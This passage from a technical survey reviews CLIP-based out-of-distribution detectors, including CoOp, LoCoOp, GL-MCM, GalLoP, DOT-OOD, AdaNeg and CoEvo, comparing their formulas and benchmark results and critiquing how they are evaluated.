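Removing the class name made almost no difference. If the learned vectors meant "not", they should have stopped working, because nothing was left to negate. The shared prompt is the only one of the three that would have to act as a general "not", and it failed. This doesn't prove that no prompt could work that way, but training didn't produce one.

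NegPrompt's shared prompts succeed because they are trained with a different loss, which works against negation. The loss makes a photograph of a dog equally similar to the negative vectors for "dog" and "horse", even though only "not a horse" is true of the photograph. NegPrompt's negative vectors are better described as reference points around the ID classes.

CLIPN has the strongest claim to have learned negation, since its training rewards the right pattern and it uses the same "no" prompts for all class names. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing photographs of dogs with four kinds of text: dog, cat, "no" dog and "no" cat. The four sets of similarities overlapped in the original CLIP, and they report that CLIPN separates them. However, their summary says the "no" cat texts score low, when they should score high. This is presumably a slip, but it affects the most important comparison.

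Two classes are also too few to rule out a shortcut. Alhamoud and colleagues found one in ConCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on negation. It separates negated captions from affirmative ones, but places nearly all the negated ones at the same point, whatever object they mention. An encoder like that could still help a detector, because the single point would serve as a fixed reference for every image. NegBench's questions would be a better test of CLIPN, but Alhamoud and colleagues did not test it.

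The distinction matters in practice when the label list itself contains negations. A radiologist might list both "lung opacity" and "no lung opacity". Alhamoud and colleagues found that introducing such a negation lowered the performance of two medical vision-language models on chest X-rays by 15.8% and 33.2%. CLIPN, LSN and NegPrompt all encode the names on the list with CLIP's original text encoder, so none of them would correct this error.

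## LoCoOp: learning prompts from a few images and their backgrounds

LoCoOp uses labelled photographs to learn better prompts for the names already on the list, whereas LSN and NegPrompt use them to learn prompts for what an image does not show. LoCoOp also treats the photographs' backgrounds as examples of OOD content. It builds on prompt learning, which adapts CLIP using a few images, and on patch features, which let CLIP compare parts of an image with text.

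### Prompts made of numbers

A prompt's wording affects CLIP's accuracy in ways that are hard to predict. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, gained more than 5% in accuracy just by adding "a" before the class name. Their method is CoOp, on which LSN and NegPrompt also build. CLIP's text encoder first converts each word into a vector of 512 numbers, so it also accepts vectors that correspond to no word. CoOp puts $M$ such vectors in front of each class name:

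$$\text{prompt}_k = [V]_1\,[V]_2 \cdots [V]_M\,[\text{name}_k]$$

With $M = 16$ there are 8,192 numbers to learn, and in the standard version all classes share them. For each labelled image, training computes CLIP's ordinary class probabilities and adjusts these numbers to raise the probability of the right class. Both encoders stay frozen. With 16 images per class, CoOp's accuracy was on average about 15% higher than with hand-written prompts across eleven datasets. On ImageNet-1k, with the CLIP-B model used in most detection papers, accuracy rises from 67.0% to 72.1% with the same number of images.

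*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that the learned vectors generalize poorly to classes they weren't trained on, even within the same dataset. A user who adds a class may therefore have to train them again.

Training for accuracy alone can also harm detection. The loss depends only on how well the right name matches the image compared with the other names, and any part of the picture may contribute to that match. If most of the dogs stand on grass, training can lower the loss by making the vector for "dog" more similar to grass. An empty lawn then matches "dog" better, but an accuracy test won't reveal this because it contains no empty lawns. *LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives this explanation for CoOp's weak detection results. Since all classes share the learned vectors, CoOp can't add grass to "dog" alone. Presumably it learns something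 more general, such as encoding each thing together with its usual surroundings.

### Comparing parts of an image with the list

CLIP-B's image encoder divides a picture into a grid of 14 × 14 patches. In the version of CLIP built on a ResNet, the last step combines the patches into one vector by a weighted average:

$$v = \sum_i a_i\, P(u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ describes patch $i$, $P$ projects it into the space shared with text, and the weights $a_i$ add up to one. Leaving out the sum gives each patch its own vector $v_i = P(u_i)$, which can be compared with the class names without further training. A similar shortcut works for the transformer version, CLIP-B.

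These patch vectors are poor classifiers, because CLIP's training only compared whole images with captions. Using all the patches and no whole-image vector, Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2024), in *GalLoP*, classified 12.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 66.6% for the whole-image vector. Patches can still be useful as a second opinion. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, compute the MCM score for every patch, take the highest, and add it to the ordinary score:

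$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x) + \lambda \max_{i,k} \frac{e^{\cos(v_i, t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(v_i, t_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature is again 1, so each term measures the best name's lead over the average. The table shows made-up leads for a list that includes "dog" but not "piano".

| Photograph | Lead, whole image | Largest lead of any patch | Sum with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog filling the frame | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
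| A small dog beside a piano | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| A piano alone | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The whole-image vector of the second photograph mixes dog and piano, so "dog" is only slightly ahead, and MCM would probably reject the picture. But one patch shows little except the dog's head and clearly matches "dog". With both terms, the picture scores almost as high as the first one. In the first photograph, the patches match "dog" less well than the whole animal does because they show only bits of fur.

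The label list doesn't settle whether the second photograph, of a dog beside a piano, is ID, so neither score is wrong about it. The GL-MCM paper leaves this choice to the user, noting that most ImageNet photographs of stretchers also show people, so rejecting every picture that contains something unlisted would be impractical. But a user who sorts pictures by their main subject might prefer to reject this one. The weight $\lambda$ is meant to express that preference. With a high $\lambda$, the method accepts listed objects that appear anywhere in the image, while a low $\lambda$ favours images they dominate. In one of the paper's examples, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 swaps the ranking of two images, one with a cradle that takes up only part of the picture and one with a jacamar (a bird) that fills most of it.

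However, both terms reward the presence of a listed object, so an image of a large dog in front of a piano passes at any value of $\lambda$. Warning about unfamiliar objects, for example on a road, requires a different kind of detector.

On the usual ImageNet-1k test, GL-MCM with $\lambda = 0.5$ lowered average FPR95 from 42.74% to 35.25%, although the patch score alone had an FPR95 of 73.59%. Miyai and colleagues also collected ID images that each contain objects of one listed class alongside unlisted objects. On the images from MS-COCO, FPR95 was 73.96% for MCM and 62.21% for GL-MCM, so such images remain hard for both methods.

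### How LoCoOp selects and uses the background

LoCoOp adds a second loss to CoOp, computed on patches that don't seem to show the labelled object. At every training step it ranks all the class names by their similarity to each patch. If the true class $y$ comes lower than a cut-off rank $R$, the patch counts as background:

$$J = \{\, i : \mathrm{rank}_i(y) > R \,\}$$

Miyai and colleagues use $R = 200$ for the thousand ImageNet classes. In a photograph of a beagle on a lawn, a patch with the dog's ear might match thirty other breeds better than "beagle", but "beagle" would still rank in the top 200, so LoCoOp does not select the patch. On a patch of lawn, "beagle" might rank 640th, so LoCoOp uses the patch as an OOD example. If the correct class ranked randomly on an unrelated patch, this cut-off would select the patch four times out of five.

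For each selected patch, let $p_{jk}$ be the probability that CLIP assigns to class $k$. The full loss for an image is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + w \sum_{j \in J} \sum_{k} p_{jk} \log p_{jk}$$

with $w = 0.25$. (The published formula leaves open whether to add or average over the patches.) The inner sum is the negative entropy of the patch's class probabilities, and it is lowest when every name gets the same probability, here 0.001. Since the image encoder is frozen, the patch vectors can't move. Training moves the text vectors instead, until no class name fits the lawn better than the others do.

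Miyai and colleagues describe this as pushing the background away from all the class names. Like NegPrompt's loss, the formula only makes the background's similarities to those names equal, but this is enough for MCM, whose score depends only on the differences between similarities.

LoCoOp performs well with cut-offs from $R = 200$ to $R = 980$, even though training at 980 uses only about one patch per image. At $R = 0$ every patch counts as background, including those showing the dog, and detection gets worse. At $R = 1{,}000$ no patch does, and LoCoOp becomes CoOp. The right value depends on the list of classes. Miyai and colleagues suggest basing it on the number of similar classes, since those can outrank the true class even on the object itself.

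They also tried selecting patches where the true class has a probability below 1/1,000, and got almost the same FPR95 (28.65% vs. 28.66%). Selecting patches with low entropy raised the FPR95 to 36.38%. This rule probably picks many of the wrong patches, because low entropy means that CLIP confidently assigns the patch to some class, which will often happen on the object.

### Results by number of images

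The table gives average FPR95 on the four usual OOD sets with ImageNet-1k as ID. The first row uses hand-written prompts and no training.

| Images per class | CoOp, MCM score | CoOp, GL-MCM score | LoCoOp, MCM score | LoCoOp, GL-MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.82% | 35.47% | – | – |
| 1 | 44.81% | 36.58% | 40.17% | 33.52% |
| 2 | 41.85% | 36.91% | 38.89% | 32.30% |
| 4 | 40.39% | 33.82% | 36.95% | 29.61% |
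| 8 | 38.52% | 31.80% | 36.00% | 28.20% |
| 16 | 36.83% | 30.67% | 33.98% | 28.66% |

With one image per class, CoOp is worse at detection than zero-shot CLIP, which is consistent with the concern about training for accuracy alone. With more images, CoOp does better than zero-shot CLIP. LoCoOp is better than CoOp in every row but takes about 1.4 times as long to train. With the GL-MCM score, LoCoOp doesn't improve with more than eight images per class.

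The choice of score matters about as much as the training. GL-MCM with no training images has a lower FPR95 than LoCoOp trained on eight images per class and scored with plain MCM, so a user with few images has reason to try GL-MCM first.

LoCoOp's advantage over CoOp comes almost entirely from the two scene datasets, SUN and Places. With 16 images and the GL-MCM score, it lowers FPR95 from 28.48% to 23.44% on SUN and from 36.49% to 32.87% on Places. The difference on Textures is less than one percentage point, and LoCoOp is slightly worse on iNaturalist. This makes sense, since the background of an object photograph is usually part of a scene. Two of the benchmark's four OOD sets consist of scenes, so it favours this kind of training.

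With one image per class, LoCoOp still has a better average than zero-shot GL-MCM, but FPR95 on iNaturalist rises from 15.18% to 24.61%. NegLabel, which requires no photographs, has an average of 25.40%, better than any in the table.

### Learning from the object instead: GalLoP

GalLoP also uses patches, but it learns from those that show the object. For each class, it takes the $k$ patches most similar to the class prompt and averages their similarities:

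$$s_k(x, c) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k(c)} \cos(v_i, t_c)$$

It then trains on this number the way CoOp trains on the whole-image similarity. It also learns a linear transformation of the patch vectors, because CLIP's own patch vectors are poorly matched to text. Four prompts use the best 10, 20, 30 and 40 patches respectively, so that one can specialise in small objects, such as a flower, and another in large ones, such as a castle. Four more prompts use the whole image. Each training image updates just one of these four, chosen at random, because they would end up alike if they were all trained in the same way.

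With 16 images per class and the GL-MCM score, GalLoP and LoCoOp detect about equally well. GalLoP had a better FPR95 (27.3% vs. 28.7%) and a slightly worse AUROC (93.2% vs. 93.5%). GalLoP has no loss for the background, which suggests that ignoring the background may work as well as training against it. Most of the gain came from combining patch prompts with whole-image prompts, since the FPR95 was 36.0% with patch prompts alone and 37.0% with whole-image prompts alone.

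### Building hard outliers from ID images

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also take outliers from the training photographs, but use crops instead of patches. They cut 256 random crops from each photograph and compare each crop with the photograph's class name. The 32 most similar crops serve as ID examples and the 32 least similar as outliers. These outliers are hard to tell from the ID examples because they come from the same photographs and may still show part of the object or its usual surroundings.

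Training fits one prompt per class to the ID crops and 100 additional prompts, which contain no class name, to the outliers. Another loss keeps the 100 prompts different from one another. The score uses Fort and colleagues' formula, with the additional prompts as negative labels learned from images. These prompts are essential to the method. On three OOD sets, the learned ID prompts alone had an FPR95 of 49.28%, worse than untrained MCM, while the full method had 26.08%.

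Bai and colleagues report an improvement of 12.16 points over LoCoOp with four images per class. This comparison excludes SUN, which they tested separately, and uses LoCoOp with the weaker MCM score. The next table includes SUN and both scores.

| Four images per class, FPR95 | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp, MCM score | 29.45% | 33.06% | 41.13% | 44.15% | 36.95% |
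| LoCoOp, GL-MCM score | 18.49% | 22.85% | 32.38% | 44.72% | 29.61% |
| ID-like prompts | 8.98% | 42.03% | 44.00% | 25.27% | 30.07% |

The two methods perform almost equally well overall on the four sets, but their strengths are on different ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that their crops tend to contain plants, animals and textures, which helps on iNaturalist and Textures but not on scenes.

They also looked at 400 random SUN images and found that 145 showed an ImageNet class. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would also accept about 95% of these, so its FPR95 on SUN would be about 34%. LoCoOp's FPR95 is 22.85%, so it rejects more than a third of the SUN images that show an ImageNet class. Whether this is a mistake depends on the same choice as with the dog and the piano. A street scene with a parked car contains a listed object, but the car is not the main subject.

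### Fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Later methods recombine these ideas. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) learns two kinds of OOD prompt alongside its ID prompts. Some have fixed labels, which bring in human knowledge, and others have learned labels. Local-Prompt (2025) keeps the whole-image prompts fixed and learns prompts for image regions. Its average FPR95 is 24.52% with 16 images per class.

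Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Fine-Tuned CLIP-OOD Detection Method with Double Loss Constraint*, go further and change CLIP's own weights, in the deep layers of both encoders. Their starting point is that CLIP's image encoder often attends to the background instead of the object, which they show with heatmaps of a few ID photographs. Their method, DOT-OOD, tries to correct this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. The "places" here are the $d$ coordinates of the image vector $v$ and those of a class's text vector $t$. The method finds a matrix $T$ that minimises

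$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,(1 - v_i t_j) - \epsilon H(T)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of $T$ and every row and column must add up to $1/d$. The vector $\hat{v} = T^{\top}v$, scaled to length 1, then replaces the image vector in two losses. The alignment loss pulls $\hat{v}$ towards the text vector of its class, and the repulsion loss makes it dissimilar to images of other classes in the batch.

The published formulas don't support the explanation in terms of attention. The cost of pairing two coordinates depends on their values and not their positions, so shuffling the coordinates of the image vector would destroy its information about the image but leave $\hat{v}$ unchanged. The coordinates of $\hat{v}$ also have the same ranking by size as those of $t$. So $\hat{v}$ takes its pattern from the class name and keeps almost nothing of the image. Unless the code differs from the formulas, the repulsion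 loss mainly pushes images away from the text of the wrong classes.

The ablations fit this reading. Adding the alignment loss to ordinary classification training lowered FPR95 only from 18.55% to 18.49%, as expected if $\hat{v}$ already follows the text. Adding the repulsion loss instead lowered it to 15.90%, and adding both lowered it to 14.09%. Without the transport step it rose to 23.66%, so the step matters, though probably not because it redirects attention.

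DOT-OOD's 14.09% is more than ten points below Local-Prompt's result, but much of the difference comes from the score Lu and colleagues use. That score is CSP, the extension of NegLabel that NegRefine was later designed to repair. The table shows average FPR95 for four scores before and after Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning.

| Score | Original CLIP-B | After DOT-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.61% | 32.93% |
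| GL-MCM | 35.06% | 32.17% |
| NegLabel | 25.40% | 16.06% |
| CSP | 17.51% | 14.09% |

Even without fine-tuning, CSP does better than Local-Prompt. With the GL-MCM score, DOT-OOD does worse than LoCoOp, which trains only a few thousand parameters. Fine-tuning improves results with every score, but the added words contribute more than the photographs do.

Training against backgrounds seems to help little on near OOD. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, Lu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 11.20% for LoCoOp and 5.00% for untrained MCM. The OOD objects here resemble ID ones, and a cleaner background doesn't help tell a wolf from a dog. CSP had an FPR95 of 3.30%, and DOT-OOD lowered this only to 3.10%.

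Small differences between few-shot methods mean little, because a rerun can give a very different result. In the 2024 reruns included in the same comparison, LoCoOp got 29.47%, close to its original result, but NegPrompt got 37.34%, compared with 23.01% in its own paper.

### Accuracy and detection together

A detector usually works in front of a classifier, so a user needs both to be good. The table shows how well both perform on ImageNet-1k. NPOS and KNN are detectors that use a CLIP model fine-tuned on the full training set.

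| Method | Images per class | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GL-MCM | 0 | 67.0% | 35.5% |
| CoOp, GL-MCM score | 16 | 72.1% | 30.7% |
| LoCoOp, GL-MCM score | 16 | 71.7% | 28.7% |
| GalLoP | 16 | 75.1% | 27.3% |
| DOT-OOD, GL-MCM score | 16 | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| NPOS | about 1,000 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| KNN | about 1,000 | 79.6% | 42.2% |

Full fine-tuning gives the best accuracy but the worst detection. Miyai and colleagues argue that it may damage what CLIP learned in pretraining, and that a final layer trained without language more easily gives OOD images high confidence.

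LoCoOp is slightly less accurate than CoOp at classification. The paper attributes this to LoCoOp's prompts ignoring the background, which can provide useful clues, as grass does for recognising a dog. With only one image per class, LoCoOp is more accurate, at 66.9% against 66.2% for CoOp. Both are then slightly less accurate than CLIP without prompt training, so a user with one image per class gets better detection from LoCoOp but no better classification.

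GalLoP's results suggest that the trade-off isn't inevitable, since it improves on LoCoOp's accuracy by more than three points without raising FPR95. But higher accuracy doesn't by itself improve detection. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with the classification loss alone, accuracy reached 72.0%, about five points above CLIP without fine-tuning, but FPR95 with the CSP score rose from 17.51% to 18.55%. Adding their two other losses improved both accuracy and FPR95.

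## AdaNeg and CoEvo: detectors that change as images arrive

NegLabel chooses its negative labels before any outlier arrives and never changes them, so it uses the same 10,000 words whether the outliers are landscapes, fabrics or unfamiliar plants. A detector in use receives outliers, but they aren't labeled as such. AdaNeg and CoEvo adapt to the incoming images by storing the ones they classify most confidently and comparing later images with them. Researchers call this test-time adaptation.

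In *AdaNeg*, Zhang and Zhang (2024) measured how well NegLabel's words fit one set of outliers, the scenes in SUN. They scored each word with NegLabel's formula as if it were an image, using the true names of SUN's classes as the negative labels. A low score means the word is closer to the outliers' names than to the ImageNet names. NegLabel's words averaged 0.073, while AdaNeg's image-based replacements averaged 0.039.

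### What AdaNeg stores

AdaNeg starts with an empty memory that has ten slots for each of the 1,000 ImageNet names and each of the 10,000 negative labels. For every image, it computes NegLabel's score, here called $S_{\text{text}}$. If the score is below 0.25, AdaNeg treats the image as an outlier and stores its vector under the best-matching negative label. If the score is at least 0.75, AdaNeg stores the vector under the best-matching class name. It doesn't store images that score in between.

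When a label's slots are full, a new image can replace the least certain stored one, but only if the new image is more certain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -S_{\text{text}} \log S_{\text{text}} - (1 - S_{\text{text}}) \log (1 - S_{\text{text}})$$

which is highest at a score of 0.5.

The stored images then form a stand-in for each label. Let $m_{i,0}$ be the text vector of label $i$, and $m_{i,1}, m_{i,2}, \dots$ the images stored under it. For a test image with vector $v$, the stand-in is the weighted sum

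$$c_i(v) = \sum_{l} e^{-5.5\,(1 - v \cdot m_{i,l})}\, m_{i,l}$$

scaled to length 1. Stored images that resemble the test image get more weight. Two images usually have a much higher similarity in CLIP than an image and a text do, so the text vector matters mainly while a label has no stored images.

Putting the stand-ins into NegLabel's formula in place of the text vectors gives an image-based score, $S_{\text{image}}$. The final score is

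$$S_{\text{AdaNeg}} = S_{\text{text}} + 0.1\, S_{\text{image}}$$

Combining the text and image scores works slightly better than using either alone. On near OOD, Zhang and Zhang found an AUROC of 75.18% with the text score, 76.03% with the image score and 76.70% with both.

### How CoEvo updates words and images together

AdaNeg adds images but keeps NegLabel's words. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, argue that the words should change too. Their method, CoEvo, starts from the same negative labels and processes each image in four steps:

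1. It computes a text score and an image score much as AdaNeg does, and combines them into a preliminary score, $0.8\,S_{\text{text}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{image}}$.
2. It compares the preliminary score with two cut-offs. An image between them changes nothing in the memory.
3. If the score is below the lower cut-off, CoEvo adds the five dictionary words most similar to the image to the negative labels and stores the image under a negative label. If the score is above the upper cut-off, it adds the five words least similar to the image and stores the image under a class name.
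4. It recomputes both scores with the updated memory and combines them with the weights reversed, which gives the final score, $0.2\,S_{\text{text}} + 0.8\,S_{\text{image}}$.

The words and images affect each other because each new word also gets slots for storing images, and the stored images help determine how the detector handles the next image. The class names on the user's list stay fixed.

The cut-offs depend on a threshold $\delta$ and a margin $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. CoEvo sets $\delta$ where the scores on either side vary least, an idea taken from an earlier method called AdaND, and can update it over a sliding window of recent images. The lower cut-off is $\delta(1-\gamma)$ and the upper one is $\delta + \gamma(1-\delta)$. (One formula in the paper has a different lower cut-off, but the algorithm and the appendix agree on this one.)

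The reversed weights worked best in Tang and colleagues' tests, which is a better justification than their explanation that the image memory is sparse at first and becomes more reliable as it fills. The weights reverse while each image is being processed, including the first, so they don't follow the growth of the memory.

The published rule for adding words can also bring back the kind of label that NegRefine was designed to remove, because it excludes only words that are already negative labels. The words closest to a wrongly rejected dog photograph, for example, are likely to be "dog" or near-synonyms of it.

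Still, updating both words and images works better than updating either alone. FPR95 on the four usual OOD sets was 24.97% without updates, 21.77% with only the words updated, 17.41% with only the images updated, and 10.22% with both.

### What the 45.98% means

According to the paper's summary, CoEvo improves AUROC by 1.33% and reduces FPR95 by 45.98% on ImageNet-1k compared with strong negative-label baselines. The table shows the underlying results.

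| Detector | iNaturalist, FPR95 | SUN, FPR95 | Places, FPR95 | Textures, FPR95 | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% | 94.21% |
| CSP | 1.54% | 13.66% | 29.32% | 25.52% | 17.51% | 95.76% |
| AdaNeg | 0.59% | 9.50% | 34.34% | 31.27% | 18.92% | 96.66% |
| CoEvo | 0.53% | 4.42% | 23.51% | 12.42% | 10.22% | 97.95% |

Both claims are relative changes compared with AdaNeg. CoEvo reduced FPR95 from 18.92% to 10.22%, which is 8.70 percentage points, or 45.98% in relative terms. It raised AUROC from 96.66% by 1.29 points, or 1.33% in relative terms. CSP, whose words are fixed, had a lower FPR95 than AdaNeg, at 17.51%. Compared with CSP, CoEvo reduced FPR95 by 7.29 points, or about 42%.

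The improvement is large either way, but the baselines are uncertain because the same paper's speed comparison reverses the order of AdaNeg and CSP, giving them FPR95s of 17.10% and 21.33%. CoEvo is also slower, processing 408 images per second compared with 504 for AdaNeg and 962 for NegLabel.

CoEvo gains much less on near OOD. On the SSB-hard and NINCO datasets, its FPR95 was 64.64%, compared with 67.51% for AdaNeg and 69.45% for NegLabel. Its AUROC was 75.37%, below AdaNeg's 76.70% and almost the same as NegLabel's 75.18%. An outlier that resembles a listed class often gets a high or uncertain text score at first, so the detector either stores it under the wrong name or doesn't store it at all.

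### One early mistake

The next table follows a short stream of images through AdaNeg. For simplicity, the list contains only "dog" and the only negative label is "rug". The similarities are invented.

| Order | Photograph | Similarity with "dog" | Similarity with "rug" | Text score | Stored under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A shaggy white dog, lying down | 0.250 | 0.270 | 0.12 | "rug" |
| 2 | A black dog | 0.280 | 0.200 | 1.00 | "dog" |
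| 3 | Another white dog | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.60 | Not stored |

The first dog image matches "rug" slightly better than "dog", so AdaNeg stores it as an outlier under "rug" before computing the final score. It therefore compares the image with a copy of itself, which reinforces the mistake.

Suppose the third image has a similarity of 0.85 with the first dog and 0.70 with the black dog. Its similarities with the stand-ins for "rug" and "dog" are then about 0.85 and 0.70. At a temperature of 0.01, the image score is practically 0. If AdaNeg had not stored the first dog, "rug" would still have only its text vector, with a similarity of 0.258, and the image score would be practically 1. The mistake therefore lowers the final score from 0.70 to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.65, AdaNeg wrongly rejects the third dog.

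The same mistake does more harm in CoEvo because CoEvo gives the image score a weight of 0.8. If we keep the same cut-offs and ignore any added words, the third dog's final score falls from 0.92 to 0.12.

In CoEvo, the mistake can also lead to more mistakes. Suppose a fourth image, again of a white dog, has a text score of 0.30 and an image score of 0 because of the stored mistake. Its preliminary score is 0.24, just low enough for CoEvo to store it as another outlier and add five words that resemble it. Without the first mistake, the preliminary score would have been 0.44 and the memory would have stayed the same. AdaNeg doesn't have this feedback because it uses only NegLabel's fixed text score to choose what to store.

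Both methods skip uncertain images to limit such errors. Tang and colleagues found that a wider margin improved detection up to a point. For AdaNeg, a wide margin helped on far OOD and a narrow one on near OOD, where even real outliers tend to get uncertain scores. AdaNeg's replacement rule can also remove a mistake. The first dog's score of 0.12 is fairly uncertain, so AdaNeg drops it once ten clearer outliers have arrived under "rug". But this could take a long time if outliers are rare, and AdaNeg may never remove a mistake made with high confidence.

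A detector can improve on average but still fail at the usual threshold. In a test with chest X-rays as ID and CT scans as OOD, AdaNeg raised NegLabel's AUROC from 63.53% to 93.48%, but FPR95 stayed at 100%. This would happen if about 6.5% of the X-rays scored below every CT scan and the rest scored above them all. AdaNeg may have stored those low-scoring X-rays as outliers, though Zhang and Zhang don't examine this.

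### When outliers are rare

The rarer OOD images are in the stream, the larger the share of stored "outliers" that are really ID images. Suppose 1% of ID images and 80% of OOD images score low enough for AdaNeg to store them as outliers. If the stream contains equal numbers of both, about one in 80 of the stored images is ID. With 100 ID images per OOD image, more than half of the stored images are ID, and with 1,000 per OOD image, about 93% are.

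Zhang and Zhang tested this with ImageNet and SUN images. They also tried a correction called AdaGap, which estimates the share of ID images from the last 10,000 decisions. When most images seem to be ID, AdaGap lowers the cut-off score below which images are stored as outliers. If the estimated share is 90%, for example, the cut-off falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The table shows FPR95.

| ID : OOD | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with AdaGap |
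|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 100 | 22.42% | 21.00% | 20.50% |
| 1 : 10 | 21.11% | 12.49% | 12.22% |
| 1 : 1 | 20.99% | 9.81% | 9.73% |
| 10 : 1 | 20.92% | 15.61% | 12.98% |
| 100 : 1 | 21.48% | 20.71% | 15.61% |
| 1,000 : 1 | 23.69% | 26.28% | 18.43% |

AdaNeg's advantage almost disappears at 100 to 1, and at 1,000 to 1 it performs worse than NegLabel. Zhang and Zhang traced the decline to misclassified images in the memory, and AdaGap's results support their diagnosis. AdaGap is the better choice for a user who expects few outliers.

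In a similar test, CoEvo had 5.27% with equal numbers of in-distribution images and outliers, and 14.77% at 100 to 1, compared with 21.55% and 19.69% for NegLabel. Its advantage shrank from 16 points to 5, and Tang and colleagues didn't test rarer outliers. The 100-to-1 stream contained only 100 outliers, so that result is rather uncertain.

These percentages may not be FPR95 in the usual sense either. In another test, with 50 ID and 40 OOD images, Tang and colleagues report 4% for CoEvo. In a single run, 4% could be two of the 50 ID images, but it can't be a whole number of the 40 OOD images. The figure therefore looks like the share of ID images that CoEvo rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images.

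Both papers also report low error rates for streams of only 90 images and suggest that detection is easier when there are fewer images than classes. This seems wrong, because each image is still compared with all thousand class names. NegLabel doesn't learn from the stream, so its expected error rate should hardly depend on the stream's length. Its error rate for 90 images was 14% in one paper and 24% in the other, about as much variation as one would expect by chance with so few images.

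### Order and changing outliers

Zhang and Zhang randomly shuffled the test images three times and found AUROCs of 96.65%, 96.69% and 96.64%. This shows that AdaNeg is stable when ID and OOD images arrive well mixed. But random shuffles of a long stream are all well mixed, so the test doesn't cover cases where a thousand ID images arrive before the first outlier, or where the outliers change halfway through.

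The second problem doesn't arise in the usual benchmark, because AdaNeg starts with an empty memory for each OOD dataset. It can fill its memory with scenes when tested on SUN and then start again for Textures. A deployed system gets no signal that a new kind of outlier is coming, so it would have no cue to clear its memory.

*TINS* runs a test with changing outliers, but not on AdaNeg or CoEvo. The four OOD datasets arrive one after another, in four different orders, and the detector keeps what it has learned. TINS learns up to 2,000 negative vectors from likely outliers and gives priority to those least similar to the ID classes. It also holds discarded vectors in a buffer and periodically restores some of them to keep the set from becoming too narrow. Without the buffer, average FPR95 rose from 6.68% on the usual benchmark to 14.11% with changing outliers, while with the buffer it rose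 from 6.72% to 9.60%.

In the TINS experiments, adding negative vectors without any safeguards also gave an FPR95 of 44.32%, much worse than NegLabel's 25.40%. This is partly because adding many vectors lowers the scores of ID images too, as it does with NegLabel. Dividing the vectors into groups, much as NegLabel does, lowered FPR95 to 24.00%, and shuffling them between groups lowered it to 9.87%. Pushing the learned vectors away from the ID classes, which is meant to limit damage from misjudged ID images, lowered it to 6.68%.

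CoEvo also keeps adding words, and its published text score has no such grouping. Its scores may therefore drift down over a long stream of images, which would make a threshold chosen at the start too strict later.

### Later detectors

*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces stored images with gradual learning. Its stand-ins start as text vectors, and each confidently classified image moves them by a small step. The steps shrink with the square root of the number of images used, so an early mistake still has more influence than a late one. The method's average FPR95 on the four usual sets was 12.79%, worse than CoEvo's 10.22%. On near OOD it did much better than CoEvo, at 52.86% compared to 64.64%.

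Other detectors from 2026 focus on the words. *Activation Matters* picks dictionary words that strongly match likely outliers. *ANTS* stores likely outliers and has a multimodal language model describe them, partly to get negative labels close enough to the ID classes to detect near-OOD images. *TTL* learns prompts from the image stream instead of using a dictionary, and it filters out unreliable examples.

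### Is the comparison fair?

Zhang and Zhang list AdaNeg with MCM and NegLabel as a zero-shot, training-free method. AdaNeg's use of test images is legitimate, since they are unlabeled and a real user could run it the same way. But NegLabel scores each image independently, while AdaNeg may already have stored thousands of images from the same OOD dataset. *TINS* lists the adaptive detectors as a separate group, which seems fairer. The TINS method also uses 16 photographs of each ID class, an advantage that AdaNeg and CoEvo don't have.

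FPR95 also favours adaptive detectors, because researchers choose the threshold after collecting all the scores. The detector never has to decide on an early image before it has seen the later ones. In use, someone has to set the threshold in advance, even though the scores change as the memory fills. A more realistic test would fix the threshold at the start, make outliers rare, change the outliers without warning, and report errors separately for early and late images.

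Neither the AdaNeg nor the CoEvo paper tests inputs chosen to mislead the detector. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their update rule may work poorly in very noisy or adversarial conditions. An attacker who can submit images could try to fill the memory with misleading examples before sending the target image. With AdaNeg, each misleading example would have to be misclassified by the fixed text score. CoEvo may be easier to mislead because each image it stores can affect whether it stores the next.

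## Do the words help, or the image encoder?

CoEvo gained more from updating its stored images than from updating its words, which raises the question of how much of CLIP's success at detection comes from text. The class names may help because CLIP learned from captions what "dog" covers, so the name alone can mark out the class. Or CLIP may simply have a better image encoder, because it learned from 400 million captioned images, while a standard ImageNet classifier learns from 1.28 million labelled photographs. If the encoder is the reason, a good score computed from the image vectors alone should work just as well, and a user with labelled photographs could do without the names.

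### Image scores and text scores on one encoder

A fair test keeps the encoder fixed and changes only the score, as Ming and colleagues did with CLIP-B and ImageNet-1k. Their image-only scores use labelled photographs, either to compute class means for the Mahalanobis distance or to train a linear classifier on the image vectors. The table shows averages over the four usual OOD sets.

| Score | Source of class information | FPR95 | AUROC |
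|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled photographs | – | 73.14% |
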